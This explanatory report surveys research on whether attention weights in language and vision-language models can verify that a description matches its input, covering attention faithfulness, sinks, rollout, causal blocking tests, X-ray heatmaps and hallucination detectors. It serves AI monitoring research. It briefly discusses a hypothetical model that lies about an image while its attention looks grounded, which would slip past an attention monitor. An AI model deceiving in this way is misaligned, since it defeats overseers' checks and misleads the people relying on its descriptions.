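# Can attention patterns verify that a model's description matches what it processed?

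## What does it mean for a description to match what a model processed?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly calculating which small piece of text is likely to come next. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images as input. People use both to describe things they have not examined themselves, such as a contract, a medical scan or a photograph of a room. Some of these descriptions are right, but others misread the input or add content that it does not support, which researchers call hallucination. A description can also be deceptive, meaning that the model represents the correct content internally but states or implies something else.

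A model computes attention weights for each word it generates. These numbers record how strongly the word draws on each part of the input. Whoever runs the model can save them and could use them to check a description. If the output mentions a kettle, for example, the weights for the word "kettle" should be largest for the part of the photograph that shows one. How much this check can verify depends on what the weights measure and on what "match" means, since a description can match a picture that played no part in producing it.

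### From a picture to tokens

Models read and write tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. For images, a separate network called the vision encoder cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers (*From Pixels to Prompts*, a 2026 textbook). The number of tokens per picture varies. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that much of the research still uses, resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and produces a 24-by-24 grid of 576 tokens. InternVL3.5 merges neighbouring patches and ends with 256 tokens, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). In the more recent Qwen3.8, which the AllSpark Team's *ResVision* (2026) examines, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so an 800-by-800 picture becomes about 625 tokens.

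A small connecting network, the projector, then converts the image tokens into the format of text tokens. The language model receives one sequence containing its standing instructions, the image tokens, the user's text and whatever it has generated so far.

One image token can cover several details. *ResVision* includes a photograph of a shoe with four white stripes, which at normal size fall across only two tokens. The model counts three stripes, but it counts four when the researchers enlarge the picture so that the stripes spread over eight tokens. A map of attention over the original tokens could not show which stripe the model missed, because the stripes share tokens. Each token also carries a good deal of information about the rest of the image, because the encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives anything. When the researchers cropped the image more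 and more tightly around one patch, the similarity between the resulting token and the original fell from 1 to 0.389 at the smallest crop, compared with about 0.26 for unrelated tokens.

The sequence passes through a stack of layers. The version of LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters (the numbers set during training) has 32 layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, the vector that represents it at that point. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how each layer computes an update from the hidden states and adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token it could write next.

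### Attention weights and attention share

Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, around it. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, eight in their original model. From the hidden states, a head computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, glosses the query as the information currently sought, the key as the label of a possible source, and the value as what that source supplies. The head then computes

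Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the length of a key vector. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how well they fit. Dividing by √dₖ stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. These are the attention weights.

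Suppose a head, at the position where the model is about to produce "kettle", compares its query with three keys and gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, and the layer uses this sum to update the hidden state. A mask sets the weight of all later tokens to zero, so the head's output depends only on the current token and earlier ones.

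A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so the head has to assign weight somewhere even when no part of the input is useful. This is one reason researchers dispute how faithful attention is as an explanation, meaning how well it reflects what caused the output.

An attention share is the sum of the weights that fall on one source. If the first two tokens in the example were image patches and the third a word, the image share at that head would be 0.91. A real model has many heads and layers, and studies differ in which weights they count and how they combine them, so an image share of 0.3 in one study is not the same quantity as 0.3 in another. *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features* (2025) averages over all heads and layers, then splits the total between the image, the prompt and the words already generated. Wang, Yang and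 colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, use only layers 20 to 27 of LLaVA-1.5, because the image dominates attention in those layers and text dominates it in most of the earlier ones. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, read the weights at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates an answer, and leave out the tokens ahead of the image because these often receive a lot of attention.

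The image's share of attention also depends on how many tokens it has. If a sequence holds 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, even attention would give the image a share of 0.90. A share of 0.50 would mean that each text token received, on average, nine times as much weight as each image token. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that image tokens consistently receive less attention per token than text tokens, although deeper layers shift some attention towards the image.

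### Accurate, grounded, and honest about looking

Whether a description is accurate is a question about the words and the picture. One can settle it without opening the model at all.

A description is grounded if the model produced it from the input, so that changing the relevant part of the input would change the words. A description can be correct without being grounded. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary subject and an edited copy that has an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen VLMs averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors on edited pictures. A correct "two ears" for an ordinary rabbit is therefore weak evidence that the model counted any ears.

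The same gap appears when models cite retrieved documents. A cited text can support a claim even though the model drew the claim from its training and attached a source that happened to agree. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization. They found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had not genuinely relied on the cited text.

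Basavaraj and Chandel tested four open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on pictures paired with true or false captions. The models answered 92.5% to 94.2% of questions correctly when the caption was true. When the caption contradicted the picture, they lost between 34.8% and 71.4% of those correct answers and repeated the caption's claim. The paper's "grounded accuracy" counts only the items that a model gets right both times. This is a strict standard, because a model that follows a false caption may still have used the picture when the two agreed. The test shows that the picture did not determine the answer, but it doesn't show that the picture had no influence.

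A model can also make statements about where it looked, such as that it checked the label in the corner. These can be false even when the description is accurate and grounded. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked each one whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. Shin (2026), in *Persona Lenses*, asked a model with four billion parameters to list where a person with given interests would look on a web page, and for how long. When the model first wrote a note about the person, the gap in reported viewing time between a fan of a topic and someone who dislikes it widened by 18 percentage points for fashion and 19 for travel. The matching gap in the model's own late-layer attention widened by 0.1 and 1.0 points. The model was simulating another person's gaze, so this is not a direct test of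 self-report, but it suggests that text about looking can change while attention hardly changes.

### Five descriptions of one kitchen

An example photograph shows a kitchen with a red kettle on a four-burner hob, a pale folded cloth on the worktop, and a knife by the sink. There is no microwave. The last column of the table is conjecture about what an attention log might contain.

| Case | Output | Accurate? | Grounded? | Attention to the image |
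|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | "A red kettle is on the hob." | Yes | Yes | Concentrated on the kettle |
| Misreading | "There is a bowl on the worktop." | No | Yes | Concentrated on the cloth |
| Lucky guess | "The hob has four burners." | Yes | No | Thin on the burners, or spread over the whole hob |
| Invention | "A microwave is in the corner." | No | No | Low, or strong on some unrelated patch |
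| Lie | "A wooden spoon is by the sink." | No | In part | Concentrated on the knife |

The lucky guess is right because most hobs have four burners, and the model would probably write the same sentence if the picture were edited to show five. The extreme case is a mirage, where the model confidently describes a picture that nobody supplied, or gives a description that would have been the same without the picture. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models kept 70–80% of their benchmark accuracy by guessing in this way, with no images.

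Wang and colleagues covered the patches that LLaVA-1.5 had attended to most and had it describe the picture again. Sometimes an object that the model had wrongly named vanished from the new description. In one case, it had misread a vague ceramic-looking area as a bowl. In other cases, such as a microwave in a kitchen without one, the word stayed and the attention moved to other patches. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model routinely attends somewhere before it names an object, wherever the name comes from. If so, attention to the image is not necessarily low when the model invents an object.

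When a model lies by calling a knife in the picture a spoon, its description still depends on the picture, since without the knife it would have had nothing to disguise. To disguise the knife, the model presumably has to draw on the patches that show it. Its attention could then look just like that of an honest model, and much like that of a model that mistook the knife for a spoon. If so, attention is better evidence of whether a description is grounded in the image than of whether it is accurate, and a low share of attention on the image would be most useful for detecting guesses and inventions.

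### The proposal and the tools for testing it

The proposed monitor logs attention during generation and raises a flag when the words do not match the input the model attended to. A weak version measures only how much the model attends to the source. It might flag any word that names an object but has a small share of its attention on the image. This version has to pick out the words that matter, because words such as "the" and "of" draw little on the image anyway. A strong version also checks whether the model attends to the right part of the source. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) makes much the same distinction and criticises detectors that sum attention over the whole image and ignore where it falls.

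A check of the strong form would be more informative, but the monitor would need to be given the kettle's location, and an invented microwave has no correct location to compare with. Alzahrani and colleagues had people mark the edited parts by hand. Using those marks, they found that attention to the counted parts was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in a Qwen model with eight billion parameters, and 19.6% higher in a Gemma model with four billion. These are averages over many pictures, whereas a monitor has to judge one description at a time.

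Even if attention takes part in producing an answer, it may not show whether the answer is right. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*. They use "Attention-Confidence Assumption" for the idea that an answer deserves more trust when attention concentrates on the relevant region, and they point out that this requires more than attention being causally involved. The evidence is also limited because outsiders can read attention weights only in models that they can download and run, and most studies use small ones with a few billion parameters.

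Researchers usually score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Basavaraj and Chandel used a low image share to predict which answers would follow a false caption, and got between 0.69 and 0.77, depending on the model. At 0.77, an answer that follows the caption has a lower image share than one that doesn't in 77 of 100 random pairs. AUROC alone does not determine the number of false alarms, which depends on the threshold and on how common the errors are.

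A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal values. It can find information that the model doesn't use. In *ResVision*, a probe read the number of shapes in a row from the image tokens with 100% accuracy, while the model got every count wrong once the shapes outnumbered the tokens. In two of the models that could not report Ferrara's alterations, a probe detected them with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. Because probes are correlational, their success shows that the information is present but not whether it affects the output.

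The logit lens passes a hidden state from a middle layer through the model's own output layer to see which words score highest. It needs no training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 2020 blog post. Applied to the image tokens over the folded cloth, it might return "cloth" or "bowl". It could also help detect lies, since *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports earlier work in which such readouts contained facts that a model had been told not to reveal.

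A causal test removes or changes part of the input or the computation and measures whether the output changes. Examples include covering the patches under "bowl" and editing the hob to have five burners. Such a test directly measures whether a description is grounded, so it is the standard for judging an attention monitor. Attention monitors take less compute, because a causal test needs at least one more run of the model for every claim it checks, while the attention weights are already available after the first run.

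## Do attention weights show which input a model used?

An attention monitor relies on the assumption that a model used the inputs it weighted heavily. In 2019 several research groups tested this assumption on small text classifiers and disagreed about what the results meant. Researchers have since run similar tests on VLMs.

### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained classifiers on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, sorting news articles, and answering questions about a short text. Most used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then weights the hidden states and adds them up, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction.

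Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. They used two such measures. The gradient estimates how much the prediction would change if the word's input changed slightly, and deletion measures how much it changes when the model runs again without the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across the datasets, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and deletion. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace conceded that neither measure is a ground truth and that unimportant words add noise to τ. But noise alone cannot explain the low figures, because τ between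 attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately.

They also expected different attention weights to produce a different prediction. To test this, they kept the trained model and its hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling the weights among the words often changed the output very little, even when one word had held a large weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, the difference they found was close to the largest possible. In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste" and the alternative weights highlight "was". The model outputs 0.01, meaning clearly negative, with either set.

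One exception was the task of detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, moving the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words in such notes are almost conclusive.

In the same year, Serrano and Smith removed inputs by setting their attention weights to zero and checked how this affected the model's decision. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) summarises these tests as showing that attention is not a fail-safe indicator of importance.

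Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace later in 2019 with two objections, according to Tutek and Šnajder. First, a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second set of weights does not make the first set wrong. Second, Jain and Wallace found the alternative weights by searching after training, and a model would be unlikely to learn them by itself. To show this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to copy the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible, and it seldom learned weights like those from the search. Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment but thought it showed little, because a copy that has to reproduce the original's mistakes will tend to learn the same patterns in the data, and therefore similar attention.

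The alternative weights prove that a heatmap doesn't determine the prediction, but not that the model ignored "waste". A BiLSTM's hidden state for "was" also contains information from the surrounding words, so the effect of "waste" may reach the final layer through either position. Tutek and Šnajder consider this the main problem with interpreting attention in such models, because training doesn't force a hidden state to preserve information about its own word. They tried several ways to keep each hidden state closer to its word, such as adding the word's input vector to it, and concluded that attention could then give a faithful explanation.

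The mixing problem also affects transformers, which move information between tokens at every layer instead of in one recurrent pass. It may be less severe at each step, because a transformer adds each layer's update to the existing hidden state, much like the remedy just described. The 2019 figures can't be applied to transformers, because those classifiers used attention only once, just before the answer, so Jain and Wallace could swap the weights and leave everything else alone. In a transformer, changing the weights in an early layer changes the hidden states, and therefore the queries, keys and values, in every later layer. A choice of one word from a large vocabulary is presumably also easier to change than a choice between two labels.

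### What the value vectors add

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by the token's weight, so the weight alone does not determine how much the token contributes. For example, if one image patch has a weight of 0.60 and a value vector of length 0.2, its contribution has a length of 0.12. If another patch has a weight of 0.10 and a value vector of length 3, its contribution has a length of 0.30, which is two and a half times as large with a sixth of the weight.

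An obvious correction is to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this and eight other ways of scoring inputs in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They removed the input with the largest score and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. If the model became more confident, the input had been counting against the answer. On two models that answer questions about pictures, this happened in about 40% of cases with raw attention and about as often with value weighting.

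Attention weights and lengths are never negative, so they can't show whether an input made the model more or less confident in its answer. A model might answer "wolf" while giving its largest weight to a patch that shows a dog's collar. Covering the collar would make the model more confident in "wolf", but on a heatmap the collar would look like the reason for the answer. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced such failures from 40% to 6% on one set of picture questions and from 31% to 2% on restaurant and shop reviews. The failures also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to their text classifiers, which had far fewer layers than today's VLMs.

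### Attention sinks

In trained models, a head that has no use for the input often puts much of its weight on a few tokens that contribute little, called attention sinks. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, found one in LLaVA-OneVision, an open seven-billion-parameter VLM. Averaged over all heads and layers, about 0.3 of the model's attention went to the first token, a formatting marker that comes before the picture and the question. When they blocked all attention to this token, the model's accuracy at naming fruit in photographs rose from 64.9% to 71.1%.

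Sinks also occur inside the image. *AnswerMap* (2026) cites work by Kang and colleagues, who found that high attention lands on image tokens irrelevant to the text. These sinks can mislead a monitor that measures the image's share of attention. If the word "microwave" has an image share of 0.30 but visual sinks account for 0.20 of that, the total looks adequate even though at most 0.10 falls on tokens that could show a microwave.

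Looking at changes in attention partly solves this problem. Gupta and colleagues take a source's share of attention at each generated token and subtract its average share across all generated tokens and examples. This removes any sink that receives the same weight throughout, and what remains shows when the model draws on a source more than usual.

### Indirect flow and attention rollout

A model can also use the image at a token that barely attends to it. Suppose the token about to produce an answer puts 0.05 of its attention on the image and 0.60 on a word in the question. In an earlier layer, that word put 0.50 of its own attention on the image, so its hidden state carries information from the image. The route through the word adds 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, which brings the total attention traced to the image to 0.35. This is seven times the direct share, even if nothing else the answer token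 attends to has drawn on the image.

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, performs this calculation for every token through every layer. It averages the heads in each layer into one table of weights, A, and combines this with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of its own hidden state that each token keeps. It then multiplies the layers together:

R = Ã_L × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁, where Ã = ½A + ½I

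The equal split between A and I is an assumption, and it greatly affects the result. In the example, it halves the direct share to 0.025 and reduces the indirect share to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. The total is therefore 0.10 instead of 0.35, assuming the answer token itself took nothing from the image in the earlier layer.

Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so it has the problems described above with small values and with inputs that count against the answer. It averages the heads, which hides cases where one head carries the picture's content and the others carry grammar. It also leaves out the part of each layer that transforms a token's hidden state without using attention. The question word's hidden state contains many kinds of information, and a later head may extract only information unrelated to the picture. Rollout finds routes along which information could have travelled, but establishing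 whether the answer depended on that information requires a causal test.

### Blocking the image when attention peaks

Gupta and colleagues ran such a test on four open VLMs. They gave each model a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated maths problem, and asked it to name the fruit and then solve the problem, using fixed sentences. The image share peaked when the models produced the fruit's name and fell during the maths. When the instructions reversed the order of the tasks, the peak came later, again when the models named the fruit.

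The researchers then blocked attention to the image at chosen moments, either for only the token that the model was generating or for every token after the image. The second method also closes indirect routes through the question or the earlier words. The table gives the percentage of fruits that each model named correctly.

| Model | No blocking | At the fruit's name, current token only | At the fruit's name, all later tokens | During the words before it, all later tokens |
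|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion parameters | 65.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 | 69.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 64.9 | 33.4 | 15.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 64.8 | 36.1 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 65.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking the image at the peak did serious damage in every model, while blocking it during the lead-in ("The fruit in the image is") did none. The timing of the peak therefore shows when these models needed the picture. In both of the larger models, closing the indirect routes added about 18 percentage points to the damage, so some of the picture's content reached the fruit's name through other tokens. A monitor that records only the direct share would miss that content. The smallest model showed the opposite pattern. With only the direct route closed, it more often answered that there was no fruit or took a noun from the maths problem,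 as in "The fruit in the image is money".

Even with all routes blocked, accuracy stayed well above zero. The larger LLaVA-OneVision defaulted to common fruits such as apples and bananas, which were sometimes correct. The Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves later in the same sentence, after the researchers had restored the image.

Increasing attention can also improve answers. In another task, each picture came with a caption that misstated how two objects were arranged, and the model had to report both versions. The larger LLaVA-OneVision got both right in 21.3% of cases. When the researchers amplified its attention to the picture while it described the picture, and to the caption while it described the caption, the share rose to 49.8%. Amplifying attention to the picture throughout reduced it to 8.6%.

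These experiments test when a model draws on a source, which is what the weak monitor from the previous section needs. They do not test whether the attention falls on the right part of the picture. The timing is also slightly imprecise. Attention to the image stayed high for one step after the fruit's name, because the name was then the latest input. A log that assigns each share of attention to a single word would therefore show high attention to the photograph at the full stop after "strawberry".

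### Heatmaps of chest X-rays

Where attention falls matters most when someone treats a heatmap as evidence, as a doctor might when a model reports an enlarged heart. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) audited such heatmaps with three tests. They mainly tested MedGemma, a medical VLM with four billion parameters, in its original form and in versions with further training. They compared it with other VLMs and used two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers as controls.

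The first test compared the most attended areas with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the findings in 637 cases. The original MedGemma's attention overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes (a score of 0.037) than with shifted boxes (0.042) or randomly placed boxes (0.048 and 0.052).

The second test used more precise outlines of the abnormal areas in 643 cases. No method for drawing a VLM's heatmap placed more than 22% of the heat inside the outline. The two classifiers beat chance on every measure, which shows that the test can detect a heatmap that follows the anatomy. But one classifier was not clearly better than the VLMs. Only 20.9% of its heat fell inside the outline, and its hottest point fell inside in 37.5% of cases, compared with 42.9% for raw attention in the most heavily retrained MedGemma.

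Both tests are limited because a radiologist's marks show where the evidence is, and a model may have used something else. The third test measured what the model used. The researchers covered each of 256 patches in turn, recorded how far the model's preference for its answer dropped, and compared the resulting map with the attention map. They used Spearman's ρ, another measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. It was −0.098 for the original MedGemma, −0.050 and −0.168 for two retrained versions, and −0.117 for a general-purpose Qwen model with eight billion parameters. On a second set of X-rays, ρ for the MedGemma models was between 0.05 and 0.06. A negative value means that patches with more attention tended to matter less, but all of these values are close to zero, so the sign probably means little. With a link this weak, a doctor cannot tell from the heatmap what the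 answer came from.

Neither of the corrections described earlier helped. When Sadanandan and Behzadan measured only the size of each patch's effect, ρ for the original MedGemma was −0.263 with raw attention, −0.257 with rollout, and −0.243 with attention multiplied by its gradient. This last method had worked well on the older models that Liu and colleagues studied.

One model, LLaVA-RAD, had a weak positive correlation (ρ = 0.137) between its attention and the effects of covering patches of the X-ray. However, those effects were tiny, and the model gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time.

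Covering one patch at a time is an imperfect standard. An enlarged heart spans many patches, and covering one leaves the rest visible, so this test can miss a region that the model needs. The attention maps also averaged all the heads in layers 10 to 20, which could hide a few heads that attend to the evidence.

### Covering the regions a model attends to

Covering several attended regions at once avoids the problem of redundant patches. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) did this on V\* Bench, a set of questions about fine details in photographs, such as an object's colour or position. Their model answered 83.8% of the questions correctly with nothing covered, 77.7% with random regions covered, and 36.5% with the same number of most-attended regions covered.

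This is the strongest result for attention maps among these tests, but it does not concern a VLM's ordinary attention. Zhu and colleagues added a separate module to an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The module attends to the image whenever the model writes down something it needs to check, and passes what it extracts back to the model. Training rewarded the module for matching another vision model's map of the relevant region, provided the final answer was correct, so the module learned to mark the relevant object. Covering that object would harm any model that needed to see it. The fall in accuracy therefore shows that the map finds necessary evidence, but not that the evidence reached the answer through the module's attention.

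*AnswerMap* makes a more direct comparison for ordinary attention. It produces a map without using a model's internals. It cuts the picture into horizontal and vertical strips, shows the model each strip by itself, and asks whether the object in question is in it. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. An eight-by-eight map takes 16 runs of the model.

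They compared this map with several others, mainly on a Qwen model with four billion parameters. One test asked the model to point at an object and measured how often a map ranked that spot above a random one, where chance is 0.5. The best AnswerMap version scored 0.853 on the main set of photographs. Attention scored 0.380 even at its best layer, and rollout scored 0.457. The researchers attribute the low attention scores to sinks, because the attention maps hardly changed when the question did. The test somewhat favours AnswerMap, since asking where something is and asking the model to point at it are closely related.

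The other test removed the highest-rated eighth of the picture and counted how many correct answers changed. On questions about text in photographs, 53.4% changed with AnswerMap, 18.8% with the best attention layer, 9.5% with rollout and 8.2% with a random region, so attention had some connection with the answer. On questions about objects and their relationships, attention had no connection with the answer, since 3.0% of answers changed, compared with 4.5% for a random region.

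The result also depended on the model. In the eight-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen model, attention at the best layer scored 0.634 on the pointing test, well above chance but below AnswerMap's 0.823. A check that fails on one model may therefore work moderately well on a larger version, or the reverse.

### Choosing the heads

Most of these tests average over many heads, but only some heads affect any given word. Earlier studies found that a few heads in a VLM track object locations particularly well, so a monitor could use those "grounding heads" alone. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which heads change the word the model produces.

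The direct way to find out is to block one head's attention to the image, see how far the word's score falls, and repeat this for every head. LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 heads, which makes this too slow to do for each word. *WISH* estimates the fall from gradients:

effect ≈ Σⱼ Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σⱼ Aⱼ)

The sums run over the blocked image tokens. Aⱼ is the head's weight on token j, and the gradient Gⱼ is how fast the word's logit-lens score at that layer would rise with extra weight on that token. Ḡ is the attention-weighted average of Gⱼ over all tokens. Subtracting Ḡ accounts for blocked weight moving to other tokens.

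Suppose one head puts 0.80 of its weight on image tokens whose gradients equal the average. Its estimated effect is zero, because moving that weight elsewhere would change nothing. A second head puts only 0.10 of its weight on image tokens, but their gradients are 2 above the average, so its estimated effect is 0.10 × 2 / 0.90, or about 0.22. A monitor that measured the share of weight on the image would rank the first head above the second, even though the second has the larger estimated effect.

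Wahba and colleagues tested the method on six open VLMs, most of them with seven or eight billion parameters. They blocked the *WISH* heads' attention to the image just as a model was about to name an object. This reduced the word's probability by roughly 19% to 58% on one set of photographs and 41% to 83% on another, depending on the model. Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by about 4% at most. Heads chosen for their total attention to the image, or because their attention fell inside the object's true outline, had on average at most 37% of the effect of the *WISH* heads.

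The lead is unsurprising, since *WISH* selects heads by an estimate of nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The weak result for the other heads is more informative because it shows that a head can locate exactly the right object and still contribute little to the model naming it. Accurate location is therefore not enough reason to trust a grounding head.

Choosing heads also improved the heatmaps. Averaged over the six models, maps from the selected heads overlapped with the named object by 36.6%, compared with 26.5% when the researchers used every head with a positive score and 17.4% with random heads. The maps also showed that models often draw on an object before they name it. In "a horse", the map for "a" already highlights the horse, and covering the highlighted region makes the word "horse" less likely. These results suggest that a monitor should include words such as "a"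 and "the" at least when they come directly before a noun, although the previous section suggested it could skip them.

### When attention is faithful enough to use

The evidence best supports using attention to see when a model draws on a picture, provided that the monitor compares the share of attention on the image with the same model's normal share for that kind of word. An unusually low share at "kettle" is a reason to look more closely, but it does not establish that the model ignored the picture, because the content may have arrived through earlier tokens. Rerunning the model with every route from the image blocked would settle the question for that word. If the model still produces "kettle" with the same confidence, the picture did not determine it.

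Heatmaps that average many heads are not good enough to show which part of a picture an answer came from, at least in the general-purpose and medical VLMs tested so far. Selecting heads separately for each word is more promising, but it needs gradients, which take an extra calculation backwards through the model for every word. Attention is attractive partly because it takes little computation, and the extra calculation removes some of that advantage. Some inputs may also have no single region to find. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which the faithfulness of visual attention varied between inputs, and often no attended region was necessary by itself.

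Because results differ so much between models, anyone relying on an attention score should first test it on the model they plan to monitor. Using a few hundred pictures, they could cover the regions the score marks as important, then cover random regions of the same size instead, and compare how many answers change. If covering the marked regions changes no more answers than covering random ones, the score is not evidence of what the model used, even if its heatmaps look convincing.

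## Can attention flag claims that a source text does not support?

When a model summarises a report or answers questions about it, a monitor can compare how much the model attends to the report with how much it attends to its own earlier words. If the model has stopped drawing on the report, its next claim is more likely to be invented. Several groups have built detectors on this idea. Most of them train a classifier to weight each head instead of averaging the heads, which made many of the heatmaps in the previous section uninformative.

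### Lookback Lens

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, introduced the simplest detector of this kind. For each head, it calculates the average weight per source token and the average weight per newly written token, and combines them:

lookback ratio = source average / (source average + new average)

Suppose 100 source tokens receive 0.60 of a head's attention in total and 20 new tokens receive 0.30. The averages per token are 0.006 and 0.015, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.015), or about 0.29. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that the head gives source tokens and new tokens equal attention on average. Here the ratio is lower because new tokens average two and a half times as much attention as source tokens, even though the source receives twice as much in total. Using averages keeps a long source from raising the ratio just because it has more tokens.

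The seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has 1,024 attention heads, so each token it generates yields 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each head's ratio over a span of text and passes the averages to a logistic regression, which multiplies each average by a learned coefficient, adds the products and converts the total into a probability that the source supports the span.

To get training data, Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2 summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions. Each question came with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, compared each response with its source and listed the unsupported phrases. It found no errors in 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers. Human checkers agreed with its verdict on 68 of 70 summaries from another news dataset and 47 of 50 answers, though they saw the verdict before giving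 their own.

The researchers tested the detector in two ways. In the easier test, it scored spans that GPT-4o had already marked as supported or unsupported. In the harder one, it scored every window of eight tokens, and a window counted as unsupported if any part of it was. The table gives AUROCs for Lookback Lens, a probe on the hidden states of layer 28, and an existing entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another.

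| Spans | Trained on | Tested on | Lookback Lens | Hidden states | Entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Answers | Answers | 0.912 | 0.914 | – |
| Marked | Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | – |
| Marked | Answers | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.766 |
| Marked | Summaries | Answers | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.586 |
| Windows | Answers | Answers | 0.871 | 0.973 | – |
| Windows | Summaries | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 | – |
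| Windows | Answers | Summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| Windows | Summaries | Answers | 0.660 | 0.588 | 0.618 |

The window results matter more for a monitor, because in practice nobody marks the suspicious phrases in advance. On a new task, Lookback Lens beat both alternatives but reached only 0.66. The marked spans may also make the problem too easy. The unsupported spans contain only the wrong phrases, while the supported ones are whole correct responses or the text before the first error and after the last, so a classifier could do fairly well by telling short factual phrases from long passages.

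The scores above 0.85 for windows from the same task are probably too high. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if some neighbours fell into the training half and others into the test half, a classifier could succeed by recognising near-copies. Another of the paper's results also suggests that the scores are too high. Chuang and colleagues trained a detector for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on about 2,500 questions and tested it on a separate set. It scored 0.933 on marked spans but 0.637 on windows.

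Chuang and colleagues think the hidden-state probe transferred badly because it overfitted its training task. Hidden-state probes may not all have this problem. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) fed the text to a separate observer model and probed its hidden states. They report that a single direction in those hidden states transfers and beats their baselines by 5 to 27 points.

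A detector trained on the smaller LLaMA-2 also worked on the larger one. The two models have different numbers of attention heads, so Chuang and colleagues ran both on the same text and fitted a regression that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger model's. On marked spans, the transferred detector scored between 0.735 and 0.806, 6 to 13 points below detectors trained on the larger model. The two models are closely related, so this result is little evidence of whether a detector would transfer to an unrelated model.

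### Jagged attention

The lookback ratio measures how much attention the source gets, but not how that attention is spread across it. *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a head's attention weights change smoothly or abruptly from one source token to the next. In the paper's example, a travel text mentions a rainy season without saying when it is, and LLaMA-2 writes that it runs from December to March. The weights change more abruptly when the model writes the invented "December" than when it writes "rainy", which appears in the text.

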